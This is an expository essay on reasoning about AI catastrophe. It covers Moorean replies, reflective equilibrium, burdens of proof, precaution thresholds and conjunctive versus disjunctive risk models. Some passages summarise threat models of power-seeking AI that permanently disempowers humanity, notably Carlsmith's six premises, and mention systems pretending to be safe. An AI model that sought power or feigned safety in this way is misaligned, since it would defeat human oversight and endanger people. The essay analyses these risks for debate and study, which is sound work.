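This is a better account of Moore's reply, because it makes the reply's success depend on how credible the competing claims are. It also means that any side in a dispute can use the reply. Someone who finds AI catastrophe incredible can use it to reject a persuasive essay warning of one, and someone who finds it incredible that humans could stay in charge of machines far more capable than they are can use it to reject a reassuring essay. Both use a respectable form of argument, but neither has shown that their starting point is credible enough to justify rejecting the essay.

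### The charge of dogmatism

René Descartes recommended starting an inquiry by setting aside one's earlier opinions and readmitting them only once they have independent support. By that standard, Moore should not have relied on what he already believed. Kelly (2008) replies in *Common Sense as Evidence* that following Descartes would break the basic rule that one should take all of one's evidence into account.

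Suppose Sherlock Holmes has some clues pointing to Colonel Mustard, some to Professor Plum and some to the Reverend Green, and together they point to Plum. If Holmes used only the clues he could not possibly doubt, the few that remained might point to Green, and he would accuse the wrong man because he had ignored things he knew. On Kelly's view, philosophers who set aside their knowledge that tables exist make the same mistake. A reader can make it too if she agrees to ignore, for the sake of argument, how unlikely a claim seemed, and then doesn't take that into account when she decides what to believe.

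Kelly's defence covers only what a person actually knows, not prejudices. Anyone who rejects a theory because it conflicts with a prejudice really is dogmatic. Kelly admits that a prejudice can feel just like knowledge to the person who has it, and that people overestimate what they know far more often than they underestimate it. He says this is no reason for general despair, since everyone can tell that they know some things, such as that cows are sometimes slaughtered for food.

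The defence works well for beliefs about cows and hands. It helps much less when someone feels sure about how the next fifty years will go, because the critic is asking whether she knows this or only feels as if she does.

### The motionless Earth

A historical objection is that Moore's method would have protected many false beliefs. For centuries it was common sense that the Earth stands still. A Moorean in 1600 could have told a follower of Copernicus that the ground was obviously not moving, so there must be a mistake somewhere in his astronomy.

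Kelly replies that what people call common sense does change, but that some of it has stayed the same across periods and cultures, such as the belief that many people have lived on the surface of the Earth. He also thinks science can overturn common sense in a way that philosophical argument can't. A scientific theory can predict something that everyone but its supporters thinks will not happen. If it happens, people who found the theory absurd have a reason to accept it that they can recognise from their own starting point.

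For example, suppose someone gives a new theory one chance in ten thousand of being true. The theory makes a certain observation 99% likely, while she thinks the observation has only one chance in a hundred thousand if the theory is false. If she then sees it, the likelihood ratio is 99,000, and her probability for the theory rises from 0.01% to about 91%. She didn't have to find the theory plausible in advance or trust the person who proposed it.

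In 1851 the physicist Léon Foucault hung a heavy ball on a very long wire in Paris and let the public watch it swing. Over the day, the direction of the swing slowly turned, as it should if the Earth is rotating underneath. Astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves, but a visitor who knew no astronomy could now see an effect that she would not have expected on a motionless Earth.

Philosophical theories can rarely be confirmed by observation. For example, some philosophers hold that chairs do not exist, because there are only tiny particles arranged in the shape of chairs. Kelly remarks that nobody would confirm this view by discovering one day that there was nothing to sit on. He thinks that even if philosophers became careful enough to agree regularly, science would still pose a greater threat to common sense than philosophy would.

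He accepts that people who start with badly mistaken views about what exists may have no rational way to discover the truth by reflection, but he denies that this is a fault in the method. If an evil demon made every experiment give misleading results, good scientific practice would lead people further and further astray, and nobody thinks this makes it bad practice.

Arguments about AI are more open to this kind of test than arguments about chairs, because they include claims about what AI systems will do. A theory that AI is dangerous could predict behaviour that sceptics think will never occur, and a reassuring theory could predict that a feared behaviour won't appear even in very capable systems. Either prediction might come true. So someone who finds a conclusion about AI incredible can't rely on Kelly's reasons for thinking that philosophy seldom overturns common sense.

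### What makes a Moorean response strong

McPherson asks why Moore's reply works in some cases and not in others. In one of his examples, a person hears for the first time that a brick is mostly empty space. She raps it with her knuckles, says it is perfectly solid, and concludes that physics must be mistaken. Her argument fails, even though it has the same form as Moore's proof.

McPherson proposes comparing five things: how confident people are in each claim, whether anyone accepts the surprising claim before studying philosophy, how many kinds of belief would have to change if it were true, how well each claim fits with ordinary standards of evidence and successful science, and whether there is a credible "debunking explanation" of why the familiar claim would seem true even if it weren't. His main concern is ethics, where some philosophers defend "error theory", the view that nothing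 is morally right or wrong. It seems natural to reply that torturing children for fun is obviously wrong, so the theory must be false.

| | "I have hands" | "This brick is solid throughout" | "Torturing children for fun is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Extremely high | High, before physics | Very high |
| Support for the rival view outside philosophy | Almost none | Little, before physics | Some people doubt all morality |
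| Beliefs that would have to change | Nearly all | Those about solidity | Those about morality |
| Standards of evidence and science | Favour the claim | Favour the rival view | Compatible with the rival view |
| Debunking explanation | None that is credible | Confusing solidity with having no visible holes | Several that are credible |

McPherson thinks the last row causes the most trouble in ethics. Experiments have found that disgust affects people's moral judgements. People also change their values to suit their position, like a union leader whose views shift after promotion to management, and powerful groups have an interest in what everyone else believes is right. These explanations make a moral conviction less secure than the belief that one has hands, though none of them shows that torture is acceptable or that error theory is true. McPherson thinks error theorists need a more specific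 answer than Moore's.

He also points out that the same belief can be strong enough to defeat one argument but not another. A person in the seventeenth century could reasonably have rejected a flimsy speculation about matter by pointing to the solidity of a granite slab, but the same reply to modern physics would fail. Strong feeling is not enough to justify keeping a belief, and neither is how much else a person would have to stop believing. A devoted believer in astrology may be so confident that nothing would change his mind, and giving it up would mean giving up all of his astrological beliefs, but neither fact gives him a good reason to keep them.

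Some philosophers disagree with McPherson about particular cases. He thinks, for instance, that pointing to a table is a poor answer to someone who argues that only particles exist, but a few people have told him they find it a good one. His list has no weights, so it can't settle a close case. Two people who disagree can still use it to find which comparison they disagree about.

### Reflective equilibrium

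A person who neither rejects every surprising argument nor accepts every argument she can't refute needs a way to reconcile her beliefs. Many philosophers recommend a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. She begins with the judgements about particular cases that she holds steadily when she is calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever seems less secure, and she continues until her principles and judgements all fit together.

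Suppose someone accepts the principle that things that have never happened are very unlikely to happen soon. She also judges that in early 1969 it was quite likely that people would walk on the Moon that year. These conflict, so she might add an exception to the principle for things that many capable people are working towards with methods that seem to be succeeding. The revised principle may then change her other judgements, such as how likely companies are to build machines more capable than any person. It will be less useful for judging whether those machines would cause a catastrophe, because nobody is trying to cause one.

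Rawls wanted people to reach a "wide" equilibrium, in which they also consider all the plausible rival views and the arguments for and against them. They can then ask whether some of their starting judgements came from bias or the accidents of upbringing. A "narrow" equilibrium leaves out these rival views and arguments, so it may only make a set of prejudices more consistent.

Even the wide version doesn't guarantee good results. McPherson discusses an objection by Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett that many people endorse the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of heads a fair coin is due to land tails. Some of them might hear every argument against it and still believe it. McPherson replies that if the method instead required people to respond to the arguments correctly, it would come close to telling them to believe what their evidence supports, which is true but not very helpful.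 Kelly doesn't recommend the method either. He prefers to start from what people know rather than from what they judge on reflection.

Reflective equilibrium also might not produce agreement, because two people with the same conflict between a principle and a judgement can resolve it in opposite ways and both end up with consistent beliefs. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun, 2021) provides a model for studying this with a computer. In the model, a person starts by accepting some sentences and rejecting others. She chooses a simple theory that accounts for most of these commitments, adjusts the commitments to fit the theory without straying too far from where she began, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

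Andreas Freivogel's *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023) uses simulations to test whether different starting points lead to the same result. Reflective equilibrium increased agreement but did not bring everyone to a single position. This is mildly encouraging for people who disagree about AI. However, the simulations fix the logical connections between sentences, while people in a deep disagreement may also dispute which claims support which.

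### Common sense as a prior

Two people might come closer to agreement if they first agreed on where to start. In *Common Sense as a Prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed that a person take as her prior what a broad group of trustworthy people would think if they had her evidence and were trying to be accurate, rather than her own intuition. She should choose the group by signs of good judgement that many people would accept, not by whether its members agree with her. She then updates this prior with whatever she learns and works out for herself.

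Beckstead starts from what many people believe, since their individual biases may partly cancel out, whereas Moore relied on his own certainty. Beckstead's starting point is also easier to revise, because it is only a prior. Someone with an unusual argument can show it to sensible people outside her circle. If they examine it and remain unconvinced, she has some reason to suspect a flaw that she and her friends have missed.

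Suppose two readers put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and 30%. The proposal would replace both numbers with one, so they would disagree only about how far later arguments should move them. But they may not agree on whom to include in the group. One might want mostly people who build AI systems, while the other might object that those people earn their living from the technology and prefer historians, engineers and judges.

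The group may also have no considered judgement. If most of its members have thought about AI catastrophe for only five minutes, their answers will be first impressions, and many similar first impressions may all come from the same films and newspaper articles. The person then has to guess what the group would think after reflection, and her own intuition can easily influence the guess. Beckstead's method is therefore least useful for new questions, which trustworthy people have not had time to think about.

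### Whether a low intuition about AI is like having hands

McPherson wrote about ethics, but his comparisons also help us judge the intuition that AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Some people feel very sure of this, but few are as sure of it as they are of having hands. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, for example, is less sure that it won't happen than that she has hands.

Hardly anyone doubts that their hands exist until they hear a philosophical argument. By contrast, some people who have never heard a detailed argument about AI find it frightening, while others find the fear silly. A sceptic about AI risk who came to think a catastrophe was fairly likely would have to change her expectations about the future and perhaps some of her plans, but she could keep nearly everything she believes about physics, history and her own surroundings.

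Ordinary standards of evidence give the sceptic more support. Careful people distrust long arguments about things nobody has seen, and they notice that humanity has survived every technology so far. But no established science rules out a catastrophe, and it is debatable how much we can learn from earlier technologies about machines that could act on their own.

The intuitions on both sides also have credible debunking explanations. A sceptic might find catastrophe far-fetched only because she has never experienced anything like it, but she would lack that experience whether or not a catastrophe was coming. A worried person might find it plausible because he grew up with stories about machines that turn on their makers. Psychologists have found that intuition is reliable mainly where people have had plenty of practice with clear feedback, and nobody has had that with AI catastrophe.

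By these comparisons, an intuition that AI catastrophe is unlikely is much more like an untested forecast than like "I have hands". It may still be a good forecast. People rightly give very low probabilities to many things they can't rule out, and a forecast based on broad experience can outweigh an argument whose premises are mostly guesses. Moore needed only to be more certain that his pencil existed than that Russell's assumptions were true. Similarly, the weaker the argument for catastrophe, the less certain a sceptic needs to be to reject it.

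But a forecast should move when an argument is fairly good. Suppose the sceptic at 1% hears a valid argument for catastrophe. She had thought each of its three premises 90% likely and had treated them as unrelated to the conclusion. By the earlier calculation, she should end up at about 3.6%. She can still say that catastrophe is unlikely and that she probably accepted a false premise, but she can't reasonably say that the argument made no difference. The person with hands, who began at one in a million, would end up below four in a million and could ignore the change.

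The same comparisons support the intuition that catastrophe is almost certain no better. This intuition also concerns an event that nobody has observed, and anyone who holds it should lower their estimate when they meet a good reassuring argument, even if they suspect it contains a mistake.

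## How intuition decides who has the burden of proof

Someone who finds AI catastrophe hard to believe may ask for proof that AI is dangerous, while someone who finds it likely may ask for proof that AI is safe. Each thinks the other side has the burden of proof, meaning that their own view stands until the other side supplies enough support. dxu thought that people's starting intuitions determine which of these demands seems reasonable to them. But people use "burden of proof" for three different burdens, and a person may have one of them without the others.

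### Evidential, conversational and practical burdens

A person has an evidential burden when her claim starts out less probable than its denial. A walker who reports seeing a fox in a London park needs little evidence, but one who reports a wolf needs a lot, because London has no wild wolves.

A person has a conversational burden when it is her turn to give reasons. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) explain in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* that whose turn it is depends on what will move the discussion along. If a stranger says his name is Chris, nobody should demand proof without some reason to doubt him. If he says that the Crimean War was faked, he should give his reasons first, because people can't investigate every such claim, and he could dismiss any document they found as another fake. The burden may also fall on whoever has the records, which is why tax authorities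 ask taxpayers to document their own income. It can pass back and forth, since a person who hears a good reason must then answer it.

A person has a practical burden when she has to show enough before someone will act. Aijaz and colleagues describe a man whose ladder is too short to clean the gutters. He could borrow a longer one, but he doesn't know if it is safe. He should stay on the ground until he has good evidence that it is safe, because a fall would be far worse than dirty gutters. Nobody has to show him that the ladder is dangerous, and he may even think it is probably fine.

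This imbalance arises when one mistake would do more harm than the other. A driver at a fork on the way to an appointment loses as much by wrongly going left as by wrongly going right, so he needs no more evidence for one than for the other. Aijaz and colleagues argue that when people want only to find the truth, neither side has to meet a higher standard, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. The walker who saw a wolf needs more new evidence only because her claim starts out so improbable.

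### Whately's presumption

Richard Whately, an English clergyman and logician, gave the classic account of presumption in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). On his account, a view has a presumption in its favour when it stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, so the burden of proof lies with whoever disputes it. Whately insisted that this did not make the view probably true. He called presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground". The view keeps its place in the same way that people living in a house may stay until someone else proves a better claim to it.

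Whately gave the presumption to existing institutions, such as the Church, and the burden of proof to anyone who wanted to change them. At least one later critic has argued that Whately designed the rule to protect his own religious beliefs. Whately compared a presumption to a fortress. Troops who could easily hold a fortress may lose if they march out to fight in the open. Similarly, a person whose view has the presumption may weaken it by offering a poor proof that nobody was entitled to demand.

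Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, argues that the presumption of innocence does not require jurors to start with a low probability of guilt. He doubts that jurors can make themselves believe in a defendant's innocence without evidence, and points out that they never have to decide whether he is innocent. They decide only whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a defendant they acquit may still be guilty. Courts convict roughly 80% of the people who go to trial, so a well-informed juror might begin by thinking that the defendant is probably guilty. Laudan thinks she can still presume him innocent by setting the conviction rate aside and recognising that she has seen no proof yet.

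### A burden as a prior and a threshold

In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used probability to analyse the burden of proof. On their account, a listener needs a threshold of confidence only if she has to accept or reject the claim, as a jury does. The burden of proof then depends on how far her prior is from that threshold. Two friends who just want to become more or less confident about something have no threshold to reach, so Hahn and Oaksford thought that scholars had been too quick to apply courtroom rules to ordinary conversation.

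Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, reply that the two settings have more in common than this. They borrow an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which a man wants a friend to invest in his property and another man opposes it. The friend will invest only if convinced that it will be profitable. If both men stay silent, the friend keeps his money and the opponent gets his way. The property owner therefore bears all of what Wigmore called the risk of non-persuasion.

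A short formula gives the strength of the case that someone needs:

required likelihood ratio = threshold odds ÷ prior odds

A juror who starts at a 1% probability of guilt and convicts at 90% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 ÷ (1/99), or 891. A juror who starts at 10% and convicts at 99% needs a ratio of 99 ÷ (1/9), which is also 891. If they agree on the strength of the evidence, they will always reach the same verdict, despite their different starting points and standards.

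*On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) proves more generally that any juror who would convict after hearing some testimony, but not after hearing none, can be described as a Bayesian with a threshold. The description fits so many jurors that it reveals little about what any of them is thinking. Similarly, a person's opposition to restrictions on AI doesn't by itself show whether she thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, or thinks it is fairly likely but wants stronger proof before anyone acts.

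The prior and the threshold need separate justifications. A commenter on Laudan's post, bayesrules, supposed that convicting an innocent person is 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. To minimize expected loss, a jury should then convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 99%. The commenter warned against trying to protect the defendant through the prior as well. Gunther also applies decision theory to legal proof, giving a judge both a threshold for conviction and a prior probability of guilt.

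### How a refuted argument restores the default

Intuition affects who has the burden of proof by setting each person's prior. Suppose Nadia feels that people usually keep control of their inventions, so by default she puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%. Tom feels that people can't control something more capable than themselves, so his default is 40%. Both think governments should limit AI strictly if the chance is above 10%.

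Before hearing any arguments, Nadia opposes strict limits and Tom supports them. Only an alarming argument could change her mind, and only a reassuring one could change his. Suppose they hear an alarming argument that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 20, and a critic then refutes it. Later they hear a reassuring argument that divides the odds by 20, and a critic refutes that too.

| | Nadia | Tom |
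|---|---|---|
| Default | 1% | 40% |
| After the alarming argument | 17% | 93% |
| After its refutation | 1% | 40% |
| After the reassuring argument | 0.05% | 3% |
| After its refutation | 1% | 40% |

Nadia goes above 10% when she hears the alarming argument and drops back when it is refuted. She then considers the matter closed until somebody produces a better argument. Tom was above 10% before he heard the argument and is still above it after the refutation, so he can accept every criticism and still support limits. When the reassuring argument fails, Tom starts worrying again, while Nadia stays as calm as she was.

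Each may then seem unreasonable to the other, as in the dispute over coherence theorems. (Someone whose intuition had itself changed, like Martin earlier, would not return to the old default at all.)

Whately noted that a critic can refute a claim by overthrowing the arguments for it or by proving it false. In Thucydides' history, a Corinthian ambassador argues at Sparta that Athens will soon fall, and Pericles argues at Athens that it will probably win. Pericles contradicts the ambassador's conclusion without having to answer his arguments. Nadia can defend her view by finding faults in alarming arguments, but to change Tom's she would have to do what Pericles did and give him a positive reason to expect success.

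### Why "unproven" is not evidence against a claim

Nadia is right to say that nobody has proved AI will cause a catastrophe, but she already allowed for the weakness of the arguments when she declined to raise her probability. If she now lowers it because the case is unproven, she counts the same weakness twice. She doubts the claim mainly because it seemed unlikely to her to begin with. Saying so would be more useful, because Tom could then ask why it seemed unlikely.

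Tom makes the same mistake if he treats the lack of proof that AI is safe as a further sign of danger. Walton and Macagno quote Richard Gaskins, who wrote a book about burdens of proof and summarizes this style of argument as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Nadia and Tom can both argue this way, so the argument can't help decide between them.

Missing evidence counts against a claim if people would probably have found it had the claim been true. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's arm is broken, and an X-ray would reveal 95% of such breaks. If the X-ray shows nothing, her estimate should fall to about 0.6%. If nobody has taken an X-ray, the break is just as unproven, but her estimate should stay at 10%.

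If a theory of AI risk predicts that today's systems will openly try to seize power, and the systems don't, the theory becomes less likely. The absence of such behaviour is very weak evidence against a theory about much more capable systems, which might not predict it yet. Sceptics can fairly reply that a theory which never predicts anything observable gives them no reason to abandon their default position.

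### Who has to show what about AI

Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI. He has complained that many machine-learning researchers seem to assume that things will go well by default, and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence. He doesn't think most of them have a confident argument for this. Nearly half of those who answered one survey in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which he finds hard to reconcile with their lack of urgency. But his account is partly his impression of his opponents. Many researchers may instead distrust abstract arguments about things nobody has observed, and may hardly have believed the number they gave in the survey.

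Bensinger also objects when people call mild predictions "conservative". Yudkowsky made the same point in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. A conservative forecast of the bridge's income assumes that half as many drivers will cross as expected, while a conservative engineer assumes that ten times as many will, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods, and they want an international halt. Someone less confident than they are could still think that the burden of proof belongs to the builders, because the companies want to create something without precedent, they don't fully understand how their own systems work, and a fatal mistake would leave nobody to try again. Similarly, we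 expect the operator of a nuclear power station to show that it is safe before switching it on, rather than asking the neighbours to prove that it will melt down. The companies also hold most of the test results, just as taxpayers hold their own financial records, so they are in the best position to supply evidence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a very different default in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades, and they expect people to stay in control. The best case for putting the burden of proof on people worried about AI begins with the fact that civilisation has survived the many new technologies that were predicted to bring disaster, so anyone who says AI will be different should explain why. Developers also can't prove that nothing will ever go wrong. If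 a critic can always say that a system was only pretending to be safe, no test will satisfy him, and his demand for proof amounts to a permanent ban.

The record is evidence, but it settles less than some sceptics hope. *Elements of Rhetoric* describes an Eastern prince who heard about ice and immediately rejected the story as false because it contradicted all his experience. His doubts were understandable, but his experience came from a hot country, just as ours comes from machines that lacked people's general abilities. The comparison with a nuclear power station has a similar weakness. It assumes that advanced AI is dangerous enough to require proof of safety, as a reactor does and a new spreadsheet doesn't, but that is what the two sides disagree about.

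Both sides can also claim Whately's presumption. Companies are already developing AI, so people who want to stop them are asking for a change. But superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so people who want to build it are asking for a change too.

In Wigmore's example, everyone knew what would happen if the friend remained in doubt. With AI, what happens depends on who is in doubt. If a parliament can't decide whether to ban a kind of system, companies will carry on building it, but if a company's directors can't decide whether to build the system, nobody will build it.

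Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation about how to treat it. A reader could accept the prediction and still question the recommendation. If catastrophe is the less probable outcome, the people worried about it have the evidential burden, but the builders may still have the practical burden, for the same reason that the man at the gutters shouldn't climb a ladder that is probably fine. Showing that disaster is unlikely is therefore not enough to answer a call for precautions, though the call itself is no reason to think disaster is likely.

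### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how likely a disaster has to be before a precaution is worth taking. Suppose the precaution costs c and would certainly prevent a loss of L, and that without it the loss has a probability of p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, while the precaution costs c whatever happens. So it is worth taking when p × L is greater than c, or:

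p > c/L

If the loss from a catastrophe is a hundred times the cost of the precaution, the threshold for taking the precaution is a 1% chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% should both take the precaution, even though their estimates are 18 percentage points apart. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should refuse, although her estimate is less than two points below 2%.

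| Loss compared with cost | Threshold | Person at 0.1% | Person at 2% | Person at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10 times | 10% | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| 100 times | 1% | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5,000 times | 0.02% | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Whether the risk is 2% or 20% may therefore make no difference to a particular decision. People who disagree about it would do better to ask whether their probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold. They may also find that they disagree more about how burdensome the precaution is than about the risk.

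The rule also implies that "prove it is dangerous" and "prove it is safe" can be the same demand. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%, a developer who wants to avoid the precaution has to show that the system is at least 99% likely to be safe. The two demands differ only in who seems to lose if nobody offers any evidence, and that depends on the prior. Someone who starts with a 0.1% chance of danger already thinks the system meets the standard, so the developer has nothing to prove to her. Someone who starts at 20% would need strong evidence that the system is safe.

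### Objections to the calculation

Precautions also carry risks. A long halt to AI development might delay medicines that would save many lives, or leave the most powerful systems under the control of a few governments and companies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about that concentration of power, and prefer measures that make society better at withstanding harm. Suppose the precaution has a probability q of causing a loss as large as the one it prevents. It is then worth taking only when p exceeds c/L + q. If the threshold was 1% and q is 3%, the new threshold is 4%, and the person who puts p at 2% should no longer support the precaution.

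A precaution may also fail. If an international ban has a one in ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, because some countries would ignore it, its expected benefit falls to a tenth, and a 1% threshold for justifying the ban rises to 10%. People who favour a drastic measure therefore need to argue both that the danger is real and that the measure would work.

Another objection is that small probabilities of huge losses can justify almost anything. If human extinction is a billion times worse than the cost of some precaution, the threshold for taking it is one in a billion, and hardly anyone can be that sure about the future. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a vast disaster unless you hand over your wallet. However little you believe him, he can always threaten something worse. Someone on the other side could likewise claim that AI might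 save trillions of future lives, so even a short delay is intolerable.

The commenter on Laudan's post has seen a similar effect in the classroom. Students in Vermont generally treated the execution of an innocent person as an infinite loss, so their calculations ruled out the death penalty however strong the evidence of guilt. Some may have been happy with that result, but their choice of loss had settled the question before they looked at any evidence.

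One could cap how large a loss may count, or ignore probabilities below a certain level, but there is no agreed place to set either limit. The objection is strong against someone who wants to stop AI development over a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 2%, because people routinely insure their homes against less likely fires.

The probabilities may also be too unreliable to use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a tested theory to work from, whereas an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. If a reader can only narrow her estimate to between 0.1% and 20%, a threshold of 1% falls inside her range and she can't use the rule to decide what to do. She may then choose whichever figure suits her intuition, and the calculation will add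 nothing to it.

People worried about a catastrophe can reply that a government must still decide whether to take a precaution, even if it refuses to estimate the probability. If it accepts this way of weighing costs and rejects a precaution that costs a hundredth of what the catastrophe would, it is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1%. Sceptics can answer that a government that adopts the precaution relies just as heavily on a probability that nobody can defend.

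Uncertainty about the probability matters less when a precaution is very cheap or very expensive. If it costs 0.02% of the loss, everyone whose estimate is between 0.1% and 20% should accept it, and if it costs 50%, they should all refuse. People who can't agree on a probability could therefore start with the cheapest measures, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, though they would still have to agree on what those measures cost.

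## Why some see AI catastrophe as a long chain and others as many routes

A person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe can depend as much on how she calculates it as on the facts she uses. She might use a conjunctive model, listing all the steps that would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe and multiplying their probabilities. Or she might list the different ways a catastrophe could come about and work out the chance that at least one of them happens, which is a disjunctive model.

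### How steps and routes combine

If a catastrophe requires six independent steps, its probability is 26% (0.8⁶) when each step has an 80% chance and 1.6% (0.5⁶) when each has a 50% chance. If any one of six independent routes is enough to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all six is 53% (0.9⁶), which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. So a person who gives each step a 50% chance can end up much less worried than one who gives each route a 10% chance.

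Real steps and routes are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies are so careless that all six steps are certain. If they are not that careless, each step has an independent 60% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all six is 52%, double the 26% it would be if the steps were fully independent.

A shared cause has the opposite effect on routes. Suppose all six routes require AI systems that pursue long-range goals, that such systems have a 20% chance of existing, and that each route has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe if they do. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is now only about 20%.

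| | Independent | Example with a shared cause | All happen together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 80% | 26% | 52% | 80% |
| Six steps at 50% | 1.6% | 27% | 50% |
| Six routes at 10% | 47% | 20% | 10% |

In the second row, the shared cause makes each step 90% likely half the time and 10% likely the other half. A step can also make others less likely, as when an early accident frightens governments into acting, and the chance of all six may then be lower than if they were independent. If routes exclude one another, the chance that at least one occurs is the sum of their probabilities, which is 60% in this case.

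Any chain can also be described as a set of routes to the opposite outcome. If a catastrophe needs six independent steps, each 80% likely, there are six ways to avoid it, each 20% likely, and the chance that at least one of them occurs is 74%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) estimated a 5% chance that advanced AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand what they could do with power over people. By existential catastrophe he meant, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. He used a conjunctive model, estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

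| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
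| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying these numbers doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each number is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith called the result unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also thought he should add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI catastrophes that didn't fit all six premises. He published these figures in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

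He worried that the number of premises might affect the answer, so he also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, with roughly an even chance at each. Trump won, and Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple stage fallacy.

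*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of the fallacy. The main mistake is to judge a later stage without really assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If Trump had got through four stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50%. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because they change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. People also prefer moderate probabilities, so someone who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages. People may also forget that there is more than one way to reach a stage.

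One of Yudkowsky's examples was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people at death in the hope that someone can later revive them. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, could find no other route worth including, and had wanted cryonics to work. He also pointed out that businesses often predict how many people will complete a process by multiplying the rates for each stage, which works much better than guessing the total. He thought two supposed failures were not enough to judge the method by. That seems fair, especially since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

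In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) applied the criticism to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every step will tend to give each one about 50%, which yields 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the form of the argument. Soares's own numbers for the three-premise version came to 77%. When he tried all six premises, he got 69% and took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

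Carlsmith answered that some claims really are conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen for them to be true. For example, a person who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should multiply the probabilities of those events. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, and that a factor connecting several steps should become a premise. He didn't think a list of three premises could be artificially long, since AI has to arrive, be hard to make safe, and then defeat us.

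They also disagreed about how the steps affect one another. Soares doubted that many AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith expected a large AI disaster to provoke a strong reaction, citing the response to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But he had some sympathy with Soares's first point and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%. Agreeing on a model could not have settled this disagreement, because it is about what governments and AI systems would do.

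### The long chain to survival

Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a case for survival, with a 95% chance that at least one premise would fail. Soares objected that this still gave survival many routes and catastrophe only one. He suggested trying the reverse, with survival depending on several conditions all being met. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously and know what they are doing. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival 22.5%. Soares offered these figures as an illustration, not as his own estimate.

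Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival requires all three. If humanity had, say, a 30% chance of surviving without all three, its overall chance of survival would be about 46%.

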